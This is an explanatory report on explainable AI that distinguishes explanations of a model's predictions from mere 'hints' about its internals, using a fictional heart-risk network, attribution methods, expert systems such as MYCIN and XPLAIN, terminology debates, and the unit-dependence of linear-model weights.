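# Explanations and hints: when information about a model's internal workings explains its predictions

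## What a model's internals are and what an explanation answers

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Its methods produce many kinds of information, including numbers from inside the model, scores for each input, coloured images, rules and sentences. Some of this information explains why the model gave its output, which is what a doctor or a loan applicant would ask, but some shows only that something happened inside the model. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the two, partly because they use the words "explanation" and "interpretation" in contradictory ways.

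### Models and their internals

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that takes in a set of numbers, called features (for example, a patient's age or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph), and returns an output such as a class or a score. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the rule that connects the features to the output. It starts with a function that contains adjustable numbers, runs it on past cases with known outcomes, and changes these numbers until the outputs are close to the outcomes.

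In a neural network most of these adjustable numbers are weights. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a network as a collection of neurons in a sequence of layers. Each neuron, or unit, receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation, which goes on to the next layer as an input. Leaving aside a constant that most networks add, a unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ has the activation

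$$a = g(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n),$$

where $g$ is often the function that leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Once training ends the weights stay fixed. The activations do not: every new patient or photograph produces a new set.

A neural network's internals are its weights, its activations and the computations that connect them. Simpler models also have internals, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) groups the coefficients of a linear model and the splits of a decision tree with network weights. Anyone with a copy of a model can inspect all of these, but *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) notes that being able to examine a network's weights does not necessarily make the model more interpretable.

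### Four statements about one patient

A fictional example will help. Suppose that a hospital uses a neural network to rate each patient's risk of a heart attack. The inputs are age, cholesterol, smoking and systolic blood pressure, which is the pressure in the arteries while the heart is pumping, in millimetres of mercury. The output is a score, and a higher score means a higher risk. A patient of 67 with a systolic pressure of 172 gets a score of 2.1, which the hospital counts as high, and wants to know why. Here are four invented replies:

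- (A) "Unit 212 in layer 3 had activation 4.1."
- (B) "Systolic pressure added 0.8 to the score."
- (C) "The model rates patients over 60 with pressure above 160 as high risk."
- (D) "Sustained high pressure damages arteries."

Statement A describes only the model's internals. It may be accurate, but it contains no terms a cardiologist would use. Even an engineer could do little with it without knowing what usually activates unit 212 and how that activation affects the layers above.

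Statement B is an attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, defines attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into a contribution from each feature. The full list of contributions for this patient might be 0.9 for age, 0.8 for systolic pressure, 0.5 for cholesterol and −0.1 for not smoking, which add up to 2.1. When the features are pixels, they are usually coloured by their numbers and the colours are laid over the image as a heatmap, or saliency map.

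It is worth seeing where a number like 0.8 could come from, because B looks simpler than it is. One method that Montavon and colleagues describe, Taylor decomposition, begins by choosing a reference input $\tilde{x}$ for which the score is zero. Each feature then gets the relevance

$$R_i = \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x=\tilde{x}} \cdot (x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

that is, the slope of the score with respect to that feature, times the distance between the patient's value and the reference value. If the score climbs by 0.02 per millimetre of mercury and the reference patient has a pressure of 132, the calculation is 0.02 × (172 − 132) = 0.8. Choose a different zero-score reference patient, with a pressure of 120 and the same slope, and the contribution becomes 1.04, though nothing in the network has changed. So B is really shorthand for a longer statement that names the reference.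 For many functions the relevances also leave a remainder, which is why Montavon and colleagues call the result only a partial explanation of the score.

They separate this from sensitivity analysis, which scores each feature by the square of the slope and ignores the patient's distance from any reference. In their example of a network that detects cars in images, sensitivity scores show what would make the image more or less of a car, whereas a decomposition shows what makes it a car. A patient who asks "why 2.1?" wants to know what makes the number 2.1, but software that reports slopes would show what would raise or lower it.

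Another of their methods, relevance propagation, starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, so that the total in every layer equals the output. In the fictional network, it would assign unit 212 some share of the 2.1 and pass that share on towards the inputs. This method uses the internals at every step but can still end with a number attached to blood pressure, so information from the internals is not necessarily about them.

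XAI researchers distinguish local explanations, which concern a model's prediction for one instance, from global ones, which concern its overall behaviour. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) makes the distinction in these terms. Statements A and B are local. Statement C covers a group of patients, so it is part of a global explanation, although it also applies to the 67-year-old patient.

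The most common global explanation is a ranking of features by importance. In a random forest, a model that pools many decision trees, one standard method adds up how much each feature helps to separate the classes wherever a tree splits on it. Another method shuffles a feature's values among the cases and measures how far the model's accuracy drops. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* points out that such a ranking does not show whether higher values raise or lower the predicted risk, at what value a feature starts to matter, or how features interact. C supplies all three: a direction, a threshold of 160, and a condition on age. Despite its medical-sounding wording, C could still be false, because that wording does not guarantee that it is faithful, meaning accurate to the way the network reaches its ratings.

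Statement D is about medicine alone. It mentions no model, and it would be just as true if the hospital had never bought one.

### The prediction and the heart attack

Somebody might want to know why the network returned 2.1, which is a question about the prediction, or why this patient would have a heart attack, which is a question about the event predicted. Philosophers call the thing being explained the explanandum. D's explanandum is the heart attack, and D is the most explanatory of the four only for that question.

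Suppose that every weight leading out of the blood-pressure input is zero. The network would then give this patient the same score whether their blood pressure was 172 or 120, so the score of 2.1 must come from age, cholesterol and smoking. D is still true, and still a good reason to worry about the patient's arteries, but it doesn't explain why the network gave that score. The second explanandum may not even exist. If the patient lives to 95 with a healthy heart, there is no heart attack to explain, but the prediction still needs an explanation.

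D can help explain the prediction in one way. If high pressure damages arteries, the hospital's past records should contain more heart attacks among patients with high readings, and training on those records would tend to produce a network whose score rises with pressure. D then helps explain why the network came to depend on blood pressure. But D can't establish that the network depends on blood pressure, so someone has to establish that first by other means.

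Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020) observe in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* that a doctor is sure that high blood pressure is relevant to heart problems but much less sure which number counts as "high". The figure of 160 in statement C is a fact about the fictional network. A cardiologist could readily accept D but reject 160 as the threshold, and C would still be true of the model.

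Researchers sometimes confuse the two questions. According to Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, people use importance scores both to explain models and to find plausible causal relations in the data, independently of any model. Statement B, "systolic pressure added 0.8", describes the model's calculation, but it is easy to misread as a description of the patient's body. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that their results can be read as causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and even more rarely satisfy. A doctor who takes B to mean that treatment will lower the patient's risk by 0.8 has mistaken the model's calculation for a fact about the patient and treated an association as causal.

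### Two words with conflicting meanings

One might hope that the literature's own vocabulary would sort the four statements. It does not, because authors assign the words differently.

Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as the mapping of an abstract concept, such as a class that the network predicts, into a domain that people can make sense of, such as images or text but not the abstract vector spaces in which networks represent words. Their main example is a prototype, an artificial input that a search procedure adjusts until the network's response for the class is as strong as possible, subject to a penalty or a preference for realistic inputs. For the hospital's network, the prototype would be an imaginary patient who typifies "high risk". They define an explanation as the collection of features in the readable domain that contributed to the decision for a given example.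 They illustrate this with a heatmap of the pixels that supported a network's classification of a photograph as "boat".

By these definitions, statement B is part of an explanation, and statement A is neither an explanation nor an interpretation. Montavon and colleagues state that by "understanding" they mean understanding what the model does as a function, without trying to clarify its inner workings.

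Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "explanation" to mean a description of the mechanism that led to an output, which the earlier tutorial leaves out. Such a description is often meant to help engineers improve the mechanism. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals and values. In his example of a car's "check engine" light, the explanation is that the car's internal programming detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation for the driver is that the car needs to go to a mechanic.

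A medical example in the same report illustrates this division. A system advises doctors on whether to prescribe antibiotics for upper respiratory infections. It uses logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a coefficient, adds the products and converts the sum into a probability. For one patient, it estimates a 5 to 10 percent probability of bacterial illness. The explanation lists the coefficients and the patient's values for sore throat, fever, cough and other variables, and shows the arithmetic that leads to "no further testing nor antibiotics". The interpretation is that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping, could cause uncomfortable side effects, and could harm other people if doctors prescribe them unnecessarily.

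The interpretation is the more useful of the two to most patients. But it justifies the advice without describing how the system arrived at 5 to 10 percent, so an entirely different model with the same output could come with the same interpretation. By Broniatowski's definitions, statement A would belong in an explanation, as a small fragment of a mechanism, and so would statement B.

The two vocabularies conflict in how they use the word "explanation", though they are not exact opposites. Montavon and colleagues separate a concept from a single decision, while Broniatowski separates mechanism from meaning. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the agency's 2023 framework for managing the risks of AI, follows Broniatowski's usage, in which explainability can answer "how" a system made a decision and interpretability can answer "why". Many people outside NIST would expect an explanation to answer "why".

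Definitions of "explanation" and "interpretation" vary across the field. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) compares definitions from twelve sources. Seven define only "explanation", three define only "interpretation", and two define both. The definitions of "explanation" include three different sorts of thing, namely an assignment of causal responsibility, an approximation of a complex model, and a measure of how well an observer can understand the reasons for a decision. Dictionaries do little to clarify the difference between the two terms, since most define "interpretation" using the word "explain".

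Palacio and colleagues then offer their own definitions, in which explanation is the process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something about them, and interpretation is assigning meaning to the explanation. The facts they have in mind are low-level ones, such as parameter values and gradients. Statement A is classified differently again under these definitions, because it reports the sort of fact that an explanation would describe.

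Later work has not settled the terminology. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 articles on user studies, reports that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" interchangeably. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term.

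The most recent of these reviews, Zhong (2026) in *GFGE*, finds no consensus on how interpretability and explainability relate. Some researchers hold that a model with transparent mechanisms can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that explainable models are interpretable, but that an interpretable model may fail to yield a valid explanation. Still others treat the words as synonyms. Zhong adds another pair of definitions, in which interpretability concerns an observer making sense of something and explainability concerns communicating an account to somebody else.

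### "Explanation" and "hint"

Any definition of these terms therefore has to be stipulated. Here "explanation" means information that gives the reason for a model's prediction in terms its recipient can use. When discussing an author who defines it differently, this report uses that author's definition. "Hint" means information that reveals something about a model's internals but does not by itself give the reason for the prediction in the terms of the field where people use it. Statement A is a hint. D is neither a hint nor an explanation of the prediction, because it contains no information about the model. C could be an explanation, provided it is true of the network. B is hard to classify because "systolic pressure" is a doctor's term and "0.8 to the score" is not.

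"Hint" is this report's own label, not an established term. The closest published term is "quasi-explanation", which Kovalerchuk and colleagues use for explanations containing terms from outside the field where the model is applied. *Causality-Inspired Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes Grad-CAM, a method for making heatmaps, as giving the user "a small hint" about which parts of the image influenced the model's prediction. It uses the word in passing and doesn't define it, but the meaning is close to the one used here.

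In research on language models, "hint" has a different meaning. In experiments such as those in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is a suggestion that the experimenters plant in the prompt, like a user's stated opinion. They then ask the model why it answered as it did, and check whether its reply attributes the answer to the suggestion in the cases where it should. The rest of this report uses "cue" for a planted suggestion of this kind.

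## Rule traces and missing reasons in expert systems

Statement A is of little use to a cardiologist, partly because cardiologists do not talk about units and layers. A program built from medical statements avoids this problem, because a record of its internal workings is already in a doctor's language. Researchers tried this from the 1970s onwards with expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Their experience shows that domain vocabulary helps to explain a program's output but is not enough on its own.

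### MYCIN's answers to "why" and "how"

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. They wrote most of its medical knowledge as if-then rules. Under rule 9, for instance, an organism is probably *Neisseria* if it is round and gram-negative (one of the two main results of a common staining test). Each conclusion has a certainty factor, such as 0.8 for rule 9, which represents how strongly to believe the conclusion when the conditions definitely hold.

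MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that draw conclusions about identity and checked each rule's conditions. Any unknown condition became a new goal, which MYCIN settled by trying more rules or by asking the doctor. It recorded these steps in a "history tree", which placed each new goal below the rule that required it.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN draws its answers from the tree. The fifteenth question is whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN first restates the request as a question about why this fact is important. It then displays the next goal up, which is to find the organism's category, and rule 37, which connects the fact to that goal. Three of the rule's conditions already hold, since the organism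 is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). The remaining condition is that the patient did not acquire the infection in hospital. If that also holds, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

The doctor types WHY again, and the display moves up another level to show that the category matters because rule 3 uses it to identify the organism. The doctor then types HOW 1.3, which moves down the tree to show the basis for claim 1.3, that the organism is facultative. Rule 27 had given 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic", so MYCIN had selected "facultative". Finally, the doctor types HOW 1.1, about the gram stain, and gets the reply "You said so", with a reference to question 11.

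The English in these replies comes from the rules themselves. Every MYCIN rule is built from a library of 60 basic functions, and each function has an English template with blanks for its arguments. The printed rule is therefore a translation of the rule the program is using.

If the fictional hospital had used a program like MYCIN, statement C (over 60, with blood pressure above 160, means high risk) could have been one of its rules, and the trace would have shown it along with this patient's age and blood pressure. The closest equivalent to statement A would be the rule's source code, which the templates replace with English. MYCIN could not have produced statement B, which gives one feature's share of a score. A certainty factor rates how strongly a whole set of conditions supports a conclusion, so a certainty factor of 0.8 would not mean the same thing as the 0.8 in B.

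MYCIN's traces always end at a rule or at something the doctor entered, and the WHY and HOW commands do not give the reasons for the rule. Scott and colleagues considered their method of printing the rules sufficient, provided the rules adequately show why the program acted as it did.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes how often that condition fails. Clancey had tried to use MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline."

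This rule is easy to follow, but MYCIN contains none of the reasoning behind it. The drug settles in growing bones by chelation and permanently discolours the teeth, which doctors consider undesirable. A student who wanted to know why the program had ruled out tetracycline for a six-year-old could get the rule and the patient's age, but not the drug's effect on teeth.

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) remembers puzzling over this rule in 1975, when he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. A trace can therefore be readable to someone who knows the vocabulary and still lack the domain reason. The 1993 recollection also gives the age limit as 7, not 8. The slip is trivial, but nobody could catch it by reading the rule, because the rule gives no reason for either number.

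Clancey found that experts often did not have the reason for a rule in mind. When he asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. The steps between the child's age and the decision are the same for every patient, so a practised doctor does not need to go through them. MYCIN's trace was likewise a full record of what the program did, and it did not mention teeth because the program used no information about them.

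One can still argue that MYCIN explained its advice. "The patient is six, and the rule excludes children under 8" is true of the program, uses words that any doctor knows, and gives the reason MYCIN rejected the drug, so it meets this report's definition of an explanation. It doesn't give a reason to follow the rule. Clancey uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, but someone who distinguishes them can accept all of his observations and still call this an explanation. The justification is useful to a doctor, though. Suppose that a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug is available. To weigh the drug's harm against the danger of the infection, the doctor needs to know that the harm is to the teeth, which the rule doesn't state.

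Some of MYCIN's rules depend on definitions, on the identifying properties of an organism or on common knowledge, such as the rule that a male patient is not pregnant. Clancey thinks it reasonable to explain these rules by saying just that. His complaint concerns causal rules, but even for these it is hard to say how much to add, since a full account of chelation soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argues that a satisfying explanation has to "make contact with already known concepts", and most people are content once they hear about the effect on teeth.

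Often the familiar concept is more general than the rule, not more detailed. One of MYCIN's rules goes straight from a white blood cell count below 2.5 to three species of bacteria. Clancey fills the gap by explaining that a low count, or leukopenia, is a form of immunosuppression, and that weakened defences leave a patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body, including those three. MYCIN had no parameter for leukopenia, so the rule left out some ordinary medical concepts as well as the causes.

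A readable trace can also mislead. Another rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but on the screen it looks like a medical claim that alcoholism matters only in adults. The order of the questions is even more misleading. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which its developers entered them, so the true answer to "why ask about alcoholism before steroids?" may be that rule 535 comes before rule 543, which is only a hint.

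### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

Swartout's *XPLAIN* (1983) compares programs that give good advice without containing the reasons for it to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. Its example is the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but an effective dose is not far below a poisonous one.

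An early version of the Advisor produced explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with myxedema, a disease of the thyroid, the printout listed steps such as adding myxedema to the "reasons of reduction", removing it from a list of "degradable conditions" and setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. Most of these steps are bookkeeping, and the printout contains no plain statement that the program will lower the dose. Although it uses medical terms, it is closer to statement A than to C.

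In 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows try the Advisor. Some of their questions were about its methods, and a translation of the code could answer those. They also asked for justifications. When one person asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

To remedy this, he had a second program, XPLAIN, write the Advisor and record why it wrote each step. XPLAIN starts with a "domain model" and a set of "domain principles." The model contains facts, for example that low blood potassium increases the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. The principles are general methods for treating patients.

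One of these principles deals with anticipating a drug's toxic effects. It includes a pattern to look for in the domain model, which is a finding that can cause the same dangerous change as the drug. It also includes a method, which is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding and maintain it otherwise. When XPLAIN searches the model for digitalis, it finds two matches, low potassium and high calcium. Both increase automaticity, as digitalis does, and this can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. XPLAIN fills in the method for each finding, then breaks each instruction into smaller ones until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication. It keeps the whole tree of steps and the facts it matched.

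When the finished program asks a doctor for a potassium level, the doctor can type "why?". In an earlier paper on the system, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout shows where each part of the reply comes from. The first sentence says that the system is anticipating digitalis toxicity, and it comes from the higher goal. The next two explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase automaticity, and they come from the matched facts. The last says that the system therefore reduces the dose if potassium is low, and it comes from the filled-in method. When asked the same sort of question about calcium, the old Advisor could only list goals: begin therapy, check sensitivities, check sensitivity due to calcium.

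For the heart-attack patient, a program built in this way could have produced both C and D, with a record connecting them. D (sustained high pressure damages arteries) alone could not explain the neural network's score, but in an XPLAIN program the record would show that the step involving blood pressure was included because of D.

Writing down the reasons also exposed a medical mistake in the old Advisor, whose printout had been readable and accurate about the program. The program treated myxedema as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, as low potassium does. Swartout found that myxedema did not fit the principle, which requires the effects of the condition and the drug to be at least additive, and he went back to the medical literature. Myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up in the body.

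This approach took a lot of work. Someone had to encode the facts and principles by hand, and Swartout rebuilt major portions of the Advisor without completing it. XPLAIN also couldn't explain some of its own medical constraints, including the one that caught the myxedema error. Swartout considered analysing a finished program to recover the principles behind it instead. He expected this to require much the same knowledge, with the added problem that one piece of code may fit several principles. Recovering principles from a trained neural network is harder still, because no programmer had a principle in mind for each weight.

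A recorded reason is not necessarily correct. By 1993 Clancey had come to regard the justification of a rule as a "design rationale" rather than objective proof, and pointed out that people can find any number of rationalizations for or against a rule as circumstances change. XPLAIN's record shows which medical beliefs led to a step, and it is an accurate account of the program even if those beliefs are false.

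### Explanations from a second program

MYCIN and XPLAIN built their explanations from what the program did or how it was written. Some researchers thought this tied explanations too closely to the program's workings. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, argues that a trace of one case helps only people who know the underlying rules well enough to generalize from it. The engineers who maintain the system have this knowledge, but most users don't. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, also complain that existing explanations suit engineers far better than end-users.

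One alternative was to treat explanation as a separate problem for a separate process. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) distinguishes the expert system's "line of reasoning" from the "line of explanation" that the separate process puts together. This process takes some elements of the original reasoning and looks for plausible connections between them, drawing on information that the expert system never used. If the original method is too complicated for the user, the separate process can substitute a route to the same solution that is easier to understand.

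Wick models this on human experts. People often cannot remember in detail how they solved a problem, so when someone asks, they combine what they remember with related knowledge, such as textbook material. Wick suggests that this freedom to draw on other knowledge may be part of why human explanations are so good.

However, a reconstructed explanation may not match what the system did. Suppose the hospital's program had rated the patient as high risk on cholesterol and smoking alone. The explanation could still include C and D, and a cardiologist might find them convincing. But C would be false of this program, and a doctor who relied on it would wrongly expect a lower rating once the patient's blood pressure came down. The explanation would lack faithfulness, which MYCIN's traces had because they were translations of the rules in use.

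Swartout had considered a milder departure from the truth, which he called "white lies". The old Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while a later version used a sliding scale. An explanation could describe the threshold first, because it is easier to understand, and then correct it. XPLAIN did not do this, but Swartout proposed keeping old versions of a program and a record of how they differed from the current one so that it could be done. The user would then end up with the true account, which is not guaranteed if the explanation substitutes another method, as Wick suggests.

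Whether the mismatch matters depends on what the user wants to know. Wick separates "decision explanations", which concern the steps behind a solution, from "world explanations", such as how the heart operates. To someone who only wants to know whether a diagnosis is right, a second argument for it may be more useful than a trace. Wick suggests that an expert system could assign more confidence to a hypothesis when several methods support it. But a user may mistake a world explanation for a decision explanation. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, warns of explanations that leave people happy with a conclusion but without the information they would need to refute it. A fluent reconstruction could easily have that effect.

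### Causes, inferences and meanings

Much like Wick, Southwick distinguishes scientific explanation, which accounts for something observed, from the explanation of reasoning, which describes how a person or program reached a conclusion. Explaining the heart attack is the first kind, and explaining the prediction is the second. If a dog comes in soaking wet, the hypothesis that it is raining is a scientific explanation. In Southwick's symbolic version, a program contains the fact $P$ and the rules $P \rightarrow R$ and $R \rightarrow S$. In a scientific explanation, $S$ is an observation and $P$ is a hypothesis that would account for it. An explanation of the program's reasoning reports that it had $P$, used the first rule to obtain $R$, and then used the second to obtain $S$.

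The boundary is less clear for justifications. Southwick divides explanations of reasoning into three categories and illustrates them with a program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine. A trace includes the spluttering that the driver reported and the rule that links it to the filter. A strategic explanation gives the reason for checking the fuel system first. A "deep" explanation is that a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor. This deep explanation could come from a repair manual, just as D could come from a medical textbook. It counts as explaining the program's reasoning only because it justifies a rule that the program used.

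*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes syntactic from semantic explanations. Suppose a system outputs "Socrates is mortal" from the premises that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man. A syntactic explanation describes how an inference rule combined the two premises, which suits someone who wants to understand or debug the mechanism. A semantic explanation describes what it means to be a man and to be mortal, which suits someone with no interest in the mechanism. If the same system returned "Socrates is a duck", people would distrust the output because of what it means, before looking at any of the inferences.

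By this division, MYCIN's traces explain by inference rules, even though they are in medical language. If "tetracycline" were replaced with "drug X" throughout, MYCIN would make the same inferences and print traces with the same structure. XPLAIN's replies add some of the meaning, since they connect potassium to the heart's rhythm. Atakishiyev and colleagues accept that rule-based systems can explain in detail how they operate, and reserve 'superficial "hints"' for less informative output such as saliency maps.

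A semantic explanation of the kind Clancey wanted has to include facts about the domain as well as definitions. He already knew what every word in the tetracycline rule meant, but he was missing a fact that connects the drug to children's teeth. Likewise, someone can know what "man" and "mortal" mean and have no idea why men die. Domain facts explain a program's output only if they have some recorded connection to the program, as in XPLAIN.

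The duck example shows why the mechanism still matters. Suppose someone entered the premise "All men are ducks". Together with "Socrates is a man", it validly implies "Socrates is a duck". Knowing what a duck is reveals only that something has gone wrong. We need the trace to find the premises behind the output, and some knowledge of men and ducks to see which premise is false.

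## The test of vocabulary: only terms the domain already has

MYCIN's rules were in medical language because doctors supplied them. A training procedure can produce any combination of numbers that lowers the error, whether or not doctors have a word for it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues therefore propose checking the terms people use to present a trained model. Their test rejects one of the most common ways of explaining a model, which is to list the weights of a linear formula.

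### Quasi-explainable, explainable and explained

The test uses three definitions to describe models. A model is explainable if its presentation uses only terms that already have meaning in the domain. It is quasi-explainable if the statements that explain it contain terms foreign to the domain, such as distances, weights and hidden layers. It is explained if a domain expert accepts it based both on evidence that it is accurate enough and on domain knowledge, theory or reasoning from beyond the dataset.

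One branch of a decision tree shows the difference between "explainable" and "explained". Suppose the branch assigns a case to class 1 if $x_1 > 5$, $x_2 < 7$ and $x_3 > 10$. An expert who knows what the three attributes mean can follow this rule and apply it to new cases, but may not know why it works, even if it does well on test data.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues also give a second definition, under which a model is explainable if the expert understands it and can apply it but does not yet accept it as consistent with domain knowledge. A model therefore stops being explainable once it is explained. The definition based on vocabulary allows a model to be both, and it is easier to apply to the four statements about the heart-attack patient.

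Statement A ("Unit 212 in layer 3 had activation 4.1") fails because units, layers and activations are not terms in cardiology. If the hospital can offer only statements like A, its network is quasi-explainable. Statement C ("The model rates patients over 60 with pressure above 160 as high risk") passes. A network presented through statements like C is explainable, and it becomes explained if it is accurate enough and a cardiologist accepts it on medical grounds. Statement D ("Sustained high pressure damages arteries") is one such ground. D contains only medical terms, but the definitions do not apply to it alone because it does not present a model.

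Statement B ("Systolic pressure added 0.8 to the score") is harder to classify. Kovalerchuk and colleagues discuss a very similar case, where the TreeExplainer method breaks a predicted mortality rate of 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2, one number for each of four named features. They consider this closer to a black-box explanation, because the user can't tell what the numbers mean in medicine or why it makes sense to add them. By this standard, B is a quasi-explanation even though it names a familiar measurement, so the test applies to arithmetic operations as well as to nouns.

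The definition of "explained" excludes any model that experts would reject, even when the reason for its prediction is clear. Suppose the network gives low scores to patients over 80 because the few in the hospital's records happened to be unusually healthy. "The model rates patients over 80 as low risk" is in plain language and gives the reason for an 85-year-old's low score, but no cardiologist would accept this model. Expert acceptance is a sensible standard for deciding whether to use a model, but a poor one for deciding whether somebody has explained a prediction, because the sentence about patients over 80 is most useful when it leads a doctor to reject the model.

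### Weights that depend on the unit

Many authors treat linear models, which add up weighted attributes, as easy to interpret. Kovalerchuk and colleagues say this is generally incorrect, and object to both the sum and the weights.

They object to the sum because medical attributes are usually of different kinds, and nobody in medicine adds a blood pressure to a temperature. They even doubt sums of attributes of the same kind, and ask what a weighted sum of systolic and diastolic pressure would mean (diastolic pressure is the pressure while the heart rests between beats). But doctors use such a sum to estimate mean arterial pressure, adding a third of the systolic pressure to two thirds of the diastolic. So a weighted sum can be a domain term if people in the domain have found a use for it.

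Their objection to the weights is stronger. The size of a weight depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a model scores objects with the formula $2x + 3y$, where $x$ is length in decimetres and $y$ is mass in kilograms. Mass has the larger weight. If we measure length in metres instead, the same model becomes $20x + 3y$, and length has the larger weight. Every object keeps the same score. For example, an object 12 decimetres long with a mass of 5 kilograms scores 24 + 15 = 39 either way. But someone who took the weights as measures of importance would conclude from the first formula that mass matters one and a half times as much as length, and from the second that length matters almost seven times as much as mass.

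Real regressions have this problem too. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (2024) fits a linear model to the fuel consumption of cars. The coefficient for acceleration is about 120 times as large as the one for the car's weight, but that ratio does not show which input has more effect. The known remedy is to divide each numerical input by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread, and fit the model again. If the objects' lengths have a standard deviation of 3 decimetres, the new weight for length is 6 whether length is measured in decimetres (2 × 3) or metres (20 × 0.3).

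Scaling each input by its standard deviation makes the weights comparable, but it replaces the domain's units with a statistical one. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) points out that a coefficient then no longer gives the effect of one unit of the input. A doctor could have understood an effect "per millimetre of mercury", but now gets one "per standard deviation". The comparison is also still imprecise if the inputs are correlated.

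Another solution is to leave the weights alone and report contributions. *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages* (Staniak and Biecek, 2018) defines the contribution of feature $i$ in a linear model as $(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\beta_i$, its difference from the average times its weight. This is the calculation that gave 0.8 for statement B, with the average case as the reference. If the average object is 10 decimetres long and has a mass of 4 kilograms, length contributes 2 × (12 − 10) = 4 to the score of 39, and mass contributes 3 × (5 − 4) = 3. In metres, the contribution of length is 20 × (1.2 − 1.0), which is also 4, because the weight is multiplied by ten and the difference is divided by ten. Length contributes more than mass in both units, even though mass has the larger weight when length is in decimetres. Subtracting the average also keeps contributions the same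 when the origin of a scale changes, as in a switch from Celsius to kelvin, which adds the same amount to every temperature.

Something similar holds for a feature's importance across all cases. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) proves that rescaling a feature in a linear model changes the coefficients but not how much any good model relies on that feature.

So the change of units is a good argument against raw weights but not against B. It also weakens the complaint about adding unlike things. A weight has its own unit, such as points per millimetre of mercury, so multiplying it by a pressure gives points. The contributions of age and cholesterol are also in points, so the model never adds a pressure to an age. The remaining foreign term in B is "the score". If the hospital's network gave the probability of a heart attack within ten years, B could be in percentage points, which doctors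 use every day, though it would still have to name the average patient as its reference.

### Replacing the line with rules

As a remedy, Kovalerchuk and colleagues convert the linear model into rules. With two attributes, a linear classifier separates the classes with a straight line on a graph. They replace this line with a staircase and turn each step into a rule that gives a range for each attribute.

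Suppose an object belongs to class 1 if $2x + 3y$ is above 30, where $x$ is its length, from 0 to 15 decimetres, and $y$ is its mass, from 0 to 10 kilograms. The boundary falls by 2 kilograms for every 3 decimetres of length, so five steps, each 3 decimetres wide, can approximate it over the whole range. Between 6 and 9 decimetres, the boundary falls from 6 kilograms to 4, and a step at the midpoint gives this rule: "If the length is between 6 and 9 decimetres and the mass is above 5 kilograms, the object is in class 1." The rule contains no weighted sum. If length were measured in metres, the range would be 0.6 to 0.9 and the rule would cover exactly the same objects.

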